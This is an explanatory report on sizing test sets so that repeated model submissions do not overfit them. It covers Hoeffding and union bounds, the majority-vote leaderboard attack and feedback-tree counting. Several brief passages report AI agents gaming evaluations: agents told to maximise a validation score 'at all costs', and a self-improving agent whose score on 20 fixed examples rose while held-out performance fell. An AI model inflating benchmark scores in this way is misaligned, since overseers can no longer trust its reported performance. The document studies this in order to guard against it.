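# How large a test set must be to stay reliable across a series of model submissions

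## What does it mean for a test set to overfit across a series of submissions?

A test set is a sample of labelled cases that developers keep out of training and use to estimate how well a model will do on new cases. Developers usually use the same test set for many models. A team scores one version, changes something, scores the next, and may continue for months. Each result can influence the next version, so over time the models may come to fit the particular cases in the test set better than the wider range of cases it represents. Their scores then overstate how well they will do on new cases.

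Developers commonly divide their labelled data into three parts. The training set is for fitting the model. The validation set is for comparing versions, studying errors and choosing settings, so developers look at it freely. The test set is for the final estimate. In the textbook workflow a team touches the test set once, but Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, point out that researchers in practice reuse the same benchmarks for years and choose each experiment in the light of earlier results. (A benchmark is a public task with a fixed test set on which competing models are ranked.)

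The population is the distribution of cases on which performance matters, and the n test examples are independent draws from it. A loss function scores each prediction from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, a correct answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1, so the average loss is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. A model's test loss is its average loss over the test set, and its population loss is its average loss over the population. Development starts from a baseline model H_0 and produces versions H_1 through H_T. Each version that a team scores on the test set is a submission, and T is the number of submissions that one test set has to support.

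### Empirical and distributional overfitting

*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) presents ease.ml/meter, a system built to answer a question that developers kept asking the researchers: how large do my validation and test sets need to be? *Ease.ml/ci and Ease.ml/meter in Action* (Renggli, Hubis and colleagues, 2019) describes the system as a "profiler" for overfitting and presents it alongside a sister system, ease.ml/ci, which tests whether a new model meets a stated condition, such as beating the old one.

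The quantity a developer cares about is the gap between the validation score, which she sees every day, and the population score, which she never sees. Hubis and colleagues put the test score between them:

validation loss − population loss = (validation loss − test loss) + (test loss − population loss)

They named the first bracket *empirical overfitting* and the second *distributional overfitting*. The equation is true of any model, since the test loss cancels. It is useful because the two kinds of overfitting have different remedies. Large empirical overfitting means the validation set is no longer reliable and the developer should get a new one. The test set needs replacing once nobody can guarantee that distributional overfitting is small.

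Anyone with both sets can compute empirical overfitting by running the model on each and subtracting the losses. Distributional overfitting cannot be calculated directly, because the population loss is an average over cases that nobody has collected. Probability theory still gives a bound, because when the examples are drawn independently, a sample average is seldom far from the population average, and large differences become rarer as n grows.

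Suppose a model errs on 9% of the validation cases and 13% of the test cases, an empirical gap of four percentage points. If the distributional gap is at most one point, the population error is between 12% and 14%, which is three to five points higher than the validation error.

Hubis and colleagues give two reasons why the system uses a test set instead of bounding the validation gap directly. First, developers inspect the validation cases and tune against them over very many iterations, so the validation set would have to be enormous for any guarantee to hold. Second, the validation cases may follow a different distribution from the test cases. In an anomaly-detection project with a telecommunications company, for instance, the validation data contained artificially injected anomalies, while the test data contained real ones from the company's history. Empirical overfitting can therefore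 combine true overfitting with a difference between the two kinds of data, and its size alone does not show how much each contributes.

Other papers use different names for these ideas. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses "adaptivity gap" for test loss minus population loss, which is exactly distributional overfitting. Bertran and colleagues use "validation set" for data that AI agents query repeatedly. In this report's terms it is a test set, because the agents get only limited feedback from it and never see the examples.

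### The definition, and what it promises

Overfitting usually describes a model that follows its training data too closely, but Hubis and colleagues apply the word to a test set. Given a submission history H_0, …, H_T and a loss function, the test set *overfits by ε* if and only if at least one model in the history has a distributional gap larger than ε in absolute value.

This definition is strict because a single score that is off by more than ε means the test set has overfit, even if all later scores are accurate. The error can make a model look either better or worse than it is. It can also come from chance alone, as when a team submits one model, chosen with no knowledge of the test set, and the sample happens to be unrepresentative. Reusing the test set makes errors larger than ε more likely.

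(The definition includes the baseline H_0, whereas the paper's size calculations count the T models from H_1 onwards. One extra model makes very little difference to the required size.)

No one can observe the gaps, so no one can certify that a test set has not overfitted. We can only guarantee that the probability that at least one model in the history has a gap above ε is less than δ, where ε is the tolerance, δ is the failure probability, and 1 − δ is the confidence.

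Hubis and colleagues illustrate this with the development history of a system that detects emotions in text, an entry in a 2019 research competition. Its developers went through eight versions, adding different word representations along the way. With T = 8, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, there is at least a 90% probability that all eight test accuracies lie within one percentage point of the corresponding population accuracies. When this holds, if the fifth version gets 83% on the test set, its population accuracy is between 82% and 84%. The 90% refers to the draw of the test set, so if a hundred teams each drew a test set this way, on average at most ten would have any score off by more than a point. This guarantee requires about 80,000 labelled examples for the ordinary form of the system, by a calculation that depends on what feedback the developers receive.

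Much of the need for a larger test set comes from requiring all eight scores to be accurate at the same time. A weaker guarantee would give each score separately a 90% chance of being accurate to within a point. If the eight errors were independent, the chance that all eight scores were accurate would then be 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. Scores from one shared test set are not independent, so the real figure would differ, but it could still fall far short of 90%. The weaker guarantee is also least dependable for the score the team relies on most, because teams pick the version with the best score, and a score that is too high by luck is more likely than the others to be the best.

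Even under the strong guarantee, a test set can rank two models in the wrong order if their scores are close. With a tolerance ε of one point, versions that score 83% and 84.5% could have population accuracies of 84% and 83.5%, so the lower-scoring version would be better. The guarantee ensures the correct order only when the scores differ by more than 2ε.

### The protocol behind the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the team follows certain rules from the start. In ease.ml/meter, a developer opens a session by declaring T, ε, δ and the loss function, and provides the current validation set. The system returns the required test set size, n. Labellers, who are not the developers, then label n independent draws from the population. The system encrypts the test set so that only the labellers can read it.

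The developer submits models one at a time. After each submission she receives one of m signals instead of the test score. Each signal stands for a range of empirical overfitting, and the lowest might mean that the validation and test accuracies differ by no more than five percentage points. After T submissions the session ends, and the labellers replace the test set with a new, independent one. This replacement is called a refresh. The developer may then use the old test set as she likes.

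The test set must stay secret because the bound is calculated as if developers could learn about it only through the series of signals. Hubis and colleagues explicitly assume that labellers and developers do not communicate outside the system, for example by email. The feedback must also be no more detailed than the calculation assumed. If a team calculates n for coarse signals and then lets developers read exact scores, its test set is smaller than the guarantee requires.

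The number of submissions, T, has to be fixed in advance because the test set size, n, depends on it. A team that sizes its test set for eight submissions but makes twenty has a guarantee only for the first eight. This rule is probably the easiest to break, since development rarely stops on schedule.

The remaining conditions concern the data. The test examples must be independent draws, so a thousand near-copies of a few cases do not count as a thousand examples. The population must also stay the same throughout the session. Hubis and colleagues concede that drift is inevitable in many applications, and that in medicine and physical monitoring developers cannot always draw new samples on demand. They say the most fundamental assumption in their model of development is that the developers' decisions do not change the environment. A fraud detector would violate this assumption if its release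 led fraudsters to change their methods.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives similar conditions for AI agents that improve themselves, and adds that the starting system, H_0, must be independent of the test set. A secure procedure from the first submission onwards cannot help if H_0 learned the test answers during its original training.

### Leaked test items and changing populations

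That last case is contamination, where test items or their answers are in the training data. Recht and colleagues treat training directly on the test set as the extreme end of adaptivity, which makes sense in that it also inflates the test score. For choosing n, though, it is a separate problem. Distributional overfitting through feedback builds up over many submissions without developers seeing any test items, and a larger test set slows it down. Contamination can inflate even the first score, and adding examples doesn't help if they leak too.

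Bertran and colleagues show how much direct access to the validation data increases overfitting. They gave AI agents this data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never used.

A change in the population is a different problem from overfitting. The test set may still accurately measure performance on the old population, but we now care about the new one. Refreshing the test set helps only if the new sample comes from the new population.

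The two effects are hard to separate after the fact, as Recht and colleagues found when they rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. Write S for the old test set and D for its population, and S′ and D′ for the new ones. The change in a model's loss L then has three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

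Accuracy can drop on a new test set because of distributional overfitting on the old one, a difference between the two populations, or sampling error in the new set. When Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Sampling error could account for only about one point of that, because the new set had 10,000 images. They concluded that most of the rest came from slightly harder images in the new set, even though they had followed the original collection procedure closely, and not from a decade of reusing the old set. Later models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, yet they lost less accuracy than earlier ones. A drop on a new test set therefore measures distributional overfitting only if both samples come from the same population.

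### Why the question has returned

Hubis and colleagues had human developers in mind, and their calculations stop at a hundred submissions. AI agents now get through that many in days. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent set up by the researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments in two days to speed up the training of a small language model. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's code over eight days, and the system graded the working ones on a single fixed benchmark. Sun and colleagues ran tests of 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round, or as many as 1,600 candidates for one evaluation set. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) derives how many test examples valid reuse requires when a benchmark scores models on several criteria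 at once.

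## How large must the test set be when no submission depends on earlier results?

The simplest case is a single model finished without using the test set. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares estimating its error rate to estimating the bias of a coin. Each test example is one flip, which comes up as an error with probability equal to the model's population error rate. The test error rate is the share of flips that are errors, and the test set must have enough examples for that share to be a good estimate of the population error rate.

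The comparison works only if the test examples did not influence the model. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example makes no errors on its training data, however badly it does on new cases, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour.

### One model

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sample average can be far from its expected value. If n independent quantities each lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses its expected value by more than ε shrinks exponentially as nε² grows. For a test set:

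P(|test loss − population loss| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The result comes from *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding, 1994), a reprint of a 1963 paper. This form uses only the range of the loss, so it holds for any model, task and population, including when the loss gives partial credit.

For the proof, let X₁, …, Xₙ be the losses on the test examples, let μ be the population loss, and let λ be any positive number.

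1. The average exceeds μ by at least ε exactly when exp(λ·Σ(Xᵢ − μ)) is at least exp(λnε).
2. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. The probability in step 1 is therefore at most the mean of exp(λ·Σ(Xᵢ − μ)), divided by exp(λnε).
3. Because the examples are independent, that mean is a product of n factors, one per example. Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor to exp(λ²/8).
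4. The bound is now exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). It is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

The same argument covers averages that are too low, and adding the two probabilities gives the factor of 2.

To get a test set size, require the right-hand side to be at most δ and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Hubis and colleagues calculate that a tolerance of ten percentage points with 95% confidence (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05) requires 185 test examples. A tolerance of one point with 99% confidence (ε = δ = 0.01) requires 26,492, or 143 times as many. The tighter tolerance increases the number by a factor of 100 and the higher confidence by a factor of only 1.4.

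A team concerned only about scores that overstate a model's performance can drop the 2 inside the logarithm, which saves about 3,500 examples at ε = 0.01. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) uses this one-sided form. This report keeps the 2 because its definition of overfitting counts errors in both directions.

### Several models, all finished before anyone sees a result

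Now suppose a team has T finished models and scores all of them on one test set. Each score is off by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the T scores is off by more than ε is at most the sum, 2T·exp(−2nε²). Requiring this to be at most δ gives

n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

This is the one-model formula with δ/T in place of δ, which divides the accepted failure probability equally among the models. With ε = δ = 0.01 and T = 10, the test set needs 38,005 examples. The union bound does not require the T errors to be independent, which matters because all the models are tested on the same sample, and an unrepresentative sample can make many of the error estimates wrong at once.

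The guarantee also covers choosing the best model after seeing the scores. The highest score is the most likely to be too high by luck, but if all T scores are within ε of their true values, the chosen model's score is too, whatever rule the team used to choose it. However, the team cannot rely on the same n if it builds further models in response to the scores.

The shares of δ need not be equal. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) proves the bound for any division of δ that the team chooses before seeing the data. Suppose a team with ten models and 38,005 examples gives half of δ to the model it expects to release. The tolerance falls from 1.00 to 0.89 points for that model and rises to 1.04 for the other nine.

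Development without feedback is unusual, but it does occur. In ease.ml/ci, a team can choose a mode in which the system accepts every new model and emails the test result to an address that the developers cannot read. Competitions can work this way too. The organisers of the 2019 emotion-detection contest released their 5,509 test examples only after it had ended, so Renggli and colleagues treat one entrant's eight successive versions as a case without feedback. With n already fixed, the formula gives the tolerance instead:

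ε = √( ln(2T/δ) / (2n) )

For eight versions and 90% confidence, 5,509 examples support a tolerance of about 2.1 percentage points. A tolerance of one point would take 25,376 examples, less than a third of the roughly 80,000 that Hubis and colleagues require when developers receive a signal after each of the eight versions.

### How tolerance, confidence and the number of models affect the size

The table gives the size of one shared test set when no submission depends on earlier results.

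| Models (T) | Tolerance (ε) | Failure probability (δ) | Examples (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 26,492 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 38,005 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 49,518 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 61,031 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 49,518 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 9,502 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 152,019 |

Halving ε quadruples n. n depends on T and δ only through the logarithm of T/δ, so at a tolerance of one point, each tenfold increase in T or 1/δ adds about 11,500 examples. A hundred models at 99% confidence therefore need the same size test set as ten models at 99.9%.

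The logarithm comes from the exponential in Hoeffding's inequality. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a bound on the probability that falls in proportion to 1/n. Chen (2007), in *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimation of Binomial Parameters*, quotes the sample size from a bound of this kind, 1/(4ε²δ). For one model with ε = δ = 0.01, that is 250,000 examples. For T models, replacing δ with δ/T multiplies the size by T, so ten models would need 2.5 million.

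Tolerance is therefore the expensive choice, and it becomes more expensive when a team wants to measure an improvement. To know the difference between two accuracies to within one point, the simplest method is to know each accuracy to within half a point. For 32 models at 99% confidence, Renggli and colleagues calculate 40,355 labels to measure each new model's accuracy to within a point, and 175,282 to measure its gain over the old model just as precisely. (Teams can avoid much of this cost when successive models give mostly the same answers.)

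Renggli and colleagues assume that labeling an example takes two seconds, so one person can label 14,400 in an eight-hour day. Labeling the 38,005 examples for ten models would take that person between two and three days. In their experience, many users find 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 evaluations reasonable. Teams that cannot label that many can usually cut the number about tenfold by accepting one or two more percentage points of error.

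### Where the formula asks for too many examples

The formula combines two approximations, the union bound and Hoeffding's inequality, and either can make n larger than necessary.

The more similar the models are, the more the union bound overestimates the test set size they need. Langford constructs a problem in which the models' mistakes are largely unrelated and shows that the chance of at least one failure is then at least δ − δ². With δ = 0.01 that is 0.0099, so a tighter bound would barely reduce the test set size. At the opposite extreme, ten identical models need a test set only as large as one model does. Successive versions of a real system fall somewhere in between.

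Hoeffding's inequality is loosest for models with very high or very low accuracy. When each prediction is either right or wrong, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, and each prediction contributes p(1 − p) to its variance, where p is the population error rate. This contribution is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on p, so it gives every model the test set size needed for one that is right half the time.

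Langford's derivation shows where the loss occurs. A sharper inequality, the relative entropy Chernoff bound, limits the probability of seeing an error rate of q or lower, when the true rate is p > q, to exp(−n·KL(q‖p)), where

KL(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The same form holds for error rates that are too high. Replacing KL(q‖p) with 2(p − q)², which is never larger, gives Hoeffding's version. For small gaps, KL(q‖p) is close to (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)), which equals 2(p − q)² at p = 0.5. The sharper bound therefore needs about 4p(1 − p) times as many examples as Hoeffding's, or 36% as many at an error rate of 10% and 19% at 5%. If a team can be sure that all ten of its models have population error rates of at most 5%, about 7,700 examples are enough for a one-point tolerance at 99% confidence, compared with 38,005 under Hoeffding's bound. Renggli and colleagues note that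 when the variance is about as small as ε, the required size grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

In the extreme case, a model makes no errors on the test set. Langford shows that its population error rate is then at most ln(1/δ)/n, with confidence 1 − δ. For example, if a model makes no errors on 461 examples, its error rate is at most 1% with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01). The one-sided Hoeffding formula requires about 23,000 examples. Since nobody can count on a perfect score, Langford's result is more useful for interpreting a score than for choosing n in advance.

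A team can also compute the binomial probabilities directly instead of using inequalities. The probability of a large gap depends on p, which is unknown and could take infinitely many values, but Chen proved that the worst case always occurs at one of a finite list of values, fewer than 2n + 4 when nothing is known about p. A computer can check every value on the list for a given n and raise n until the probability is low enough at all of them. If the team knows that p lies in a narrower range, the list is shorter and the required n can be much smaller.

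When p is unknown, Chen's minimum for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 is 101 examples, compared with 185 from Hoeffding's inequality. For ε = δ = 0.01, the sizes are 16,601 and 26,492. With ten models at the same settings, each model gets a failure probability of 0.001, and the sizes rise to 27,101 and 38,005. (Chen counts a gap of exactly ε as a failure, which is slightly stricter than the definition used here.) The saving shrinks from 45% to 37% to 29% as the failure probability per model falls. At p = 0.5, the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality is already right, so only a factor in front of the exponential can be improved. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding’s inequalities*, reports that the 1963 bounds were not improved until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted missing factors of this kind.

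Exact calculation is also useful after the test. In Langford's example, a classifier makes 38 errors on 100 cases. With δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the population error rate between 26% and 50%, while the exact binomial calculation bounds it between 30% and 47%. Langford recommends the exact method over the common practice of reporting the score plus or minus two standard deviations, which treats the errors as normally distributed. That practice gives an interval of zero width for a model with no test errors, even though a finite test cannot prove that a model is perfect.

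### A new test set for every submission

All these sizes depend on the models being finished before anyone sees a result. A team that wants to see every result can keep the same guarantee by drawing a new test set for each submission. Each set needs ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²) examples, so the total is

T · ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

For ten submissions with ε = δ = 0.01, this comes to about 380,000 labelled examples, ten times the size of the shared set. Labelling them at two seconds each would take one person more than 26 working days. For the eight versions of the emotion detector, Hubis and colleagues put the total at 200,000 to 300,000 labels, depending on the confidence level.

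Feedback does no harm here. Suppose the developers have seen nine scores, and even all the examples in the first nine test sets, before they finish the tenth model. The labellers draw the tenth set only after the model is fixed, so nothing in the model's history can influence which examples come up. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to the tenth score as it would to a first score, with a failure probability of at most δ/T. This holds for every possible history, so it also holds on average over all of them. The same reasoning covers each earlier submission, so by the union bound the probability of any failure among the ten scores is at most δ. The earlier results may have led the developers to build a worse model, but the new score will still measure its performance accurately.

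The new set can be collected early, as long as the model does not depend on it. Seldin suggests reserving data from the start and keeping it "in a locker" until the final evaluation.

If each new test set had the 26,492 examples needed for one model, the total would fall to about 265,000. But the 99% confidence would then hold only for each score separately, and the chance that at least one score is off by more than a point could reach 9.6%.

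Hubis and colleagues call this method resampling and use it as the baseline for their own system. It is valid under any kind of feedback, but the number of labels it needs grows slightly faster than linearly with T. A hundred submissions at the same settings would take almost five million labels. Reusing a test set saves labels only if the guarantee holds with fewer total examples than resampling needs.

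## Why is that size too small once developers see results?

The formula allows such a small shared test set because its proof assumes that every model is finished before anyone sees a score. If developers build the next model in response to earlier scores, a score can be off by several times the formula's tolerance.

### The step that fails

In the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, X₁, …, Xₙ are one model's losses on the test examples and μ is its population loss. Step 3 writes the mean of exp(λ·Σ(Xᵢ − μ)) as a product of n factors, which requires the losses to be independent. It then bounds each factor by exp(λ²/8), which requires each loss to have expected value μ. Both conditions hold for a model finished without feedback from the test set, because each loss then depends only on its own example.

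Suppose the developers chose the model after seeing earlier scores. Each of those scores was an average over all n examples, so the model is a function of the whole test set. Its loss on the first example can depend on the other 9,999, so the losses are no longer independent and the product is no longer valid. The expected loss on a test example can also differ from μ, because that example helped to determine the model. Markov's inequality and the choice of λ still hold, but without the limit on the exponential they give no useful bound. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) makes the same point more generally, that a sample average is very likely to be close to its expected value for any fixed function, but not for a function that depends on the sample.

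A team can safely pick the best of ten finished models, because the union bound covers all ten. If the team then uses the ten scores to build an eleventh model, the bound must also cover every model the team might have built if the scores had been different. Sun and colleagues base their correction on this idea, since for any one fixed history of decisions, the next candidates no longer depend on the test set.

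### A majority vote of random guesses

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) showed how large the error can become in competitions like those on Kaggle, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see each score on a public leaderboard. They described an attack that uses only random guesses.

Take a yes-or-no task in which every label is a fair coin flip. Every classifier then has a population accuracy of exactly 50%, so any systematic excess on the test set is overfitting. With n = 10,000 test examples and 1,000 random submissions, the attack runs as follows:

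1. The attacker builds 1,000 classifiers that each answer yes or no at random.
2. She submits them all and reads their test accuracies. By chance these differ a little from 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.
3. She keeps each classifier that scored above 50% and reverses all the answers of each one that scored below. A classifier that scored 49.4% now scores 50.6%. On average, the 1,000 classifiers have an edge of 0.4 points on the test set.
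4. She combines them into one classifier that gives the majority answer on every case, and submits that as number 1,001.

The final classifier scores about 60% on the test set. On any one test case, each of the 1,000 votes is right with probability 50.4%, so on average 504 votes are right, with a standard deviation of about 16. That average is a quarter of a standard deviation above the 500 votes needed, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. On a new case, each vote is right with probability 50%, and so is the majority, because the attacker used only the test labels to choose which classifiers to reverse.

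The formula for models finished in advance gives a tolerance of 2.3 points for T = 1,001 and δ = 0.05, but the actual gap is about 10 points.

(In Blum and Hardt's own version, the attacker discards the low-scoring classifiers instead of reversing them. That leaves about 500 voters and a test accuracy of about 57%. The reversing version is the one in the code that Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, published.)

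The table compares the two gaps for the same test set, again with δ = 0.05.

| Random submissions | Tolerance for models finished in advance (points) | Average gap of the majority vote (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 28.8 |

The vote's average gap exceeds the tolerance at about 36 random submissions. A larger test set doesn't raise that number, because the gap and the tolerance both shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

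### How the error grows with the number of submissions

The same calculation works for any T and n:

1. A random classifier's test accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Its average distance from 50%, in either direction, is 1/√(2πn). After the reversals, this is each classifier's average edge.
2. On one test case, the number of correct votes among T exceeds T/2 by T/√(2πn) on average, and its standard deviation is √T/2. Dividing the first by the second gives √(2T/(πn)) standard deviations.
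3. Near the middle of the bell curve, each standard deviation adds about 1/√(2π) to the probability that the majority is right. The gap is therefore about (1/π)·√(T/n).

This approximation is good when T is well below n. Blum and Hardt stated the square-root growth without a full proof, and Hardt supplied one two years later. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) reports that √(T/n) is also, up to a constant factor, the most overfitting any attacker can cause on a yes-or-no task using accuracy scores alone.

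For models finished in advance, the error grows only as √(ln T/n), so a hundredfold increase in submissions barely changes it. The same increase makes the vote's gap ten times larger. Keeping the vote's average gap within ε takes about T/(π²ε²) test examples. For 1,000 random submissions and a tolerance of one point, that is about a million examples, compared with 53,000 from the formula for finished models. Even a million examples would not guarantee a gap within one point, because that size only brings the average gap down to one point.

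Drawing a new test set for each submission would take about 53 million examples at the same settings, far more than a million. But Smith (2017) points out in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* that both numbers grow at least in proportion to T. So if developers see exact scores and may use them in any way, reusing one test set can reduce the number of examples needed by at most a constant and a logarithmic factor compared with drawing a new set each time.

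### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs many submissions but only one round of feedback. She can submit all 1,000 random classifiers on the same day, since none depends on another's score. Only the final vote is an adaptive submission. A limit on the total number of submissions would therefore stop her, but a limit on how often developers can react to results would not.

She doesn't need to see any test cases, because her classifiers are random rules that she can apply to any case, and she learns about the labels only through the scores. Neither encrypting the test set nor keeping its items out of the training data protects against this attack. In a typical Kaggle competition the cases are public and only the labels are secret, so the attacker can submit random lists of labels. She doesn't have to know which labels count towards the score. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with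 12,000 labels, 4,000 of them used for the public leaderboard. The vote did much better than chance on those 4,000 and stayed at about 50% on the other 8,000.

The attack works best when there are only two possible labels. With more classes, a random guess is right less often, and a wrong guess reveals less about the correct answer. Feldman and colleagues tried to overfit to ImageNet's 50,000 test images, which have 1,000 possible labels. They used the predictions of a real model with about 75% accuracy to narrow down the likely labels for each image. Their best attack gained about three points from 5,000 submissions. On a yes-or-no task with the same T and n, the simple vote would gain about ten points.

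### Rounding, noise and withheld scores

The attacker also needs fairly precise scores, because she has to tell which classifiers did better than chance. In an extreme example from Smith, scores have unlimited precision and the loss allows partial credit, so the last digits of a single score could encode the entire test set. A second submission could then be right on exactly those examples and wrong everywhere else. Ordinary accuracy reveals far less, since it can take only n + 1 values.

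According to Blum and Hardt, the attack still works when each reported score is within 1/√n of the true test score, which is one percentage point for n = 10,000. Hardt later proved this for errors of up to half that size. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which is precise enough for the attack to work on test sets of up to ten billion examples.

Coarser rounding can weaken the attack, but rounding to the nearest whole point is not coarse enough. At that level, all scores between 49.5% and 50.5% appear as 50%, and the attacker leaves those classifiers out. About 317 of the 1,000 remain, with an average edge of 0.76 points, and their majority vote scores about 61%. This is slightly higher than before, because the classifiers closest to 50% were adding more noise than information. Rounding to the nearest two points lowers the result to about 56%. With rounding to the nearest five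 points, almost every random classifier appears as exactly 50%, and the attacker learns nothing.

Even five-point rounding fails if a boundary falls at 50%. If the system rounded down to a multiple of five, 49.9% would appear as 45% and 50.1% as 50%. The attacker would then know which side of 50% each classifier was on, which is all the vote uses. Feedback with only two possible values can therefore be enough for the full attack. Hardt notes that an attacker who already knows the labels of some easy cases can use them to shift her scores, which may let her move them to a boundary. More generally, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an attacker with unlimited computing power can defeat any scoring rule that doesn't use randomness, including rounding, after roughly n submissions.

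Adding random noise to the scores makes it harder to tell lucky submissions from unlucky ones. In Hardt's simulations, noise three times as large as the chance variation in the scores removed most of the attack's effect. With 10,000 examples, that noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and lowers the vote's test accuracy from 60% to about 53%. It also makes an honest developer's scores less accurate.

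A system can also withhold most scores. Blum and Hardt's Ladder reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. Among 1,000 random classifiers, the best score changes about seven times, so the attacker sees very few scores.

### Honest developers who keep what works

Many developers try a change, keep it if the test score rises and drop it if the score falls. Suppose a team tries 20 changes, none of which improves or harms the model on the population. Each change affects a different 100 of the 10,000 test cases and is as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one. By chance, about ten of the changes raise the score, by an average of 0.08 points each. The team keeps those and ends up with a test score 0.8 points higher, although the model is no more accurate on the population.

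As in the attack, the team selects lucky results and adds them together. The effect is smaller here because there are only 20 submissions, and the false gain is still below the 1.8-point tolerance that the formula gives for 20 finished models at 95% confidence. With 100 such changes, the false gain would be about four points and the tolerance about two.

Methods that seem careful can produce much larger errors. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who had 10,000 attributes for predicting a yes-or-no label. She kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the training data and showed the same relationship in a separate test set of 10,000 examples. Of these, she combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into one classifier and scored it on the same test set. It scored over 63%,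 although the labels were random, so its true accuracy was 50%. The score was too high because checking each attribute against the test set had selected those that happened to fit those particular examples.

AI agents that improve themselves can follow the same rule of keeping whatever raises the score. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), an agent repeatedly changed how it selected evidence and used its memory to answer questions, keeping each change that raised its score on 20 fixed examples. Averaged over five runs, its score on those examples rose by as much as 24 points. On 100 separate examples, the gain peaked at 5 points after the first round, and by the tenth round the agent scored 2 points lower than at the start. The agent also used the 20 examples to devise its changes, which gave it more information than a series of scores would. Twenty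 examples is also a very small sample.

Real developers usually have reasons for their changes beyond the last score, which should make their errors smaller than an attacker's, but this is hard to turn into a guarantee. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) notes that researchers had long answered the pessimistic bounds by saying that real analysts are not adversaries, but had struggled to define what makes them safer. Without such a definition, a guarantee has to cover every way developers might use their feedback, including the majority vote.

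## How does counting possible feedback histories give a valid size?

A developer who reacts to results could build many more models than she submits, because a different result could have led her to a different next model. If she receives only one of a few signals after each submission, the number of models she could build is finite. Someone who knew how she would respond to every signal could list all these models before the labellers draw the test set. A test set large enough for every model on the list is also large enough for the few she submits. Hubis and colleagues used this argument to calculate test set sizes for ease.ml/meter, following Blum and Hardt's proof for the Ladder.

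### The tree of possible models

Suppose a system has two possible signals (m = 2) and a developer builds two versions after her baseline (T = 2). Signal 1 means the validation and test accuracies are close, and signal 2 means they are far apart. She submits the baseline, H_0. After signal 1 she would add features, and after signal 2 she would simplify the model, so there are two possible versions of H_1. She submits the one she built and receives another signal. There are then four possible versions of H_2, one for each history (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2).

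These possibilities form a tree with H_0 at the root. Two branches lead from H_0 to the versions of H_1, and two more lead from each of those to the versions of H_2. The tree contains six models besides H_0, but in a real session the developer follows one path and builds only two of them.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the tree depends only on how the developer would respond to each possible signal. The test set determines which path she follows, but not which model is at each point in the tree. This restores the conditions that Hoeffding's inequality needs. For example, the model she would build after signals 2 and 1 is the same whichever examples the labellers draw. Its losses on the test examples are therefore independent, and their expected value is its population loss.

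Let N be the number of models in the tree. The union bound can now cover all of them at once, so the probability that at least one is off by more than ε is at most 2N·exp(−2nε²). If none of them is off by that much, then neither is any model on the developer's path, whichever path she takes. The required size is therefore the one for models finished in advance, with N in place of T:

n ≥ ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²)

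The developer builds a particular model only if certain signals occur. Test sets that produce those signals are not typical samples, so the model's score may be wrong more often on them than on test sets in general. Suppose a history occurs once in a thousand sessions, and when it does, the next model's score is off by more than ε half the time. The probability of both is 1 in 2,000. That can't be higher than the probability that the same model's score is off by more than ε on an ordinary random test set, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which the score is off. The union bound adds up these joint probabilities, so using it doesn't require knowing how accurate a score is once a history has occurred.

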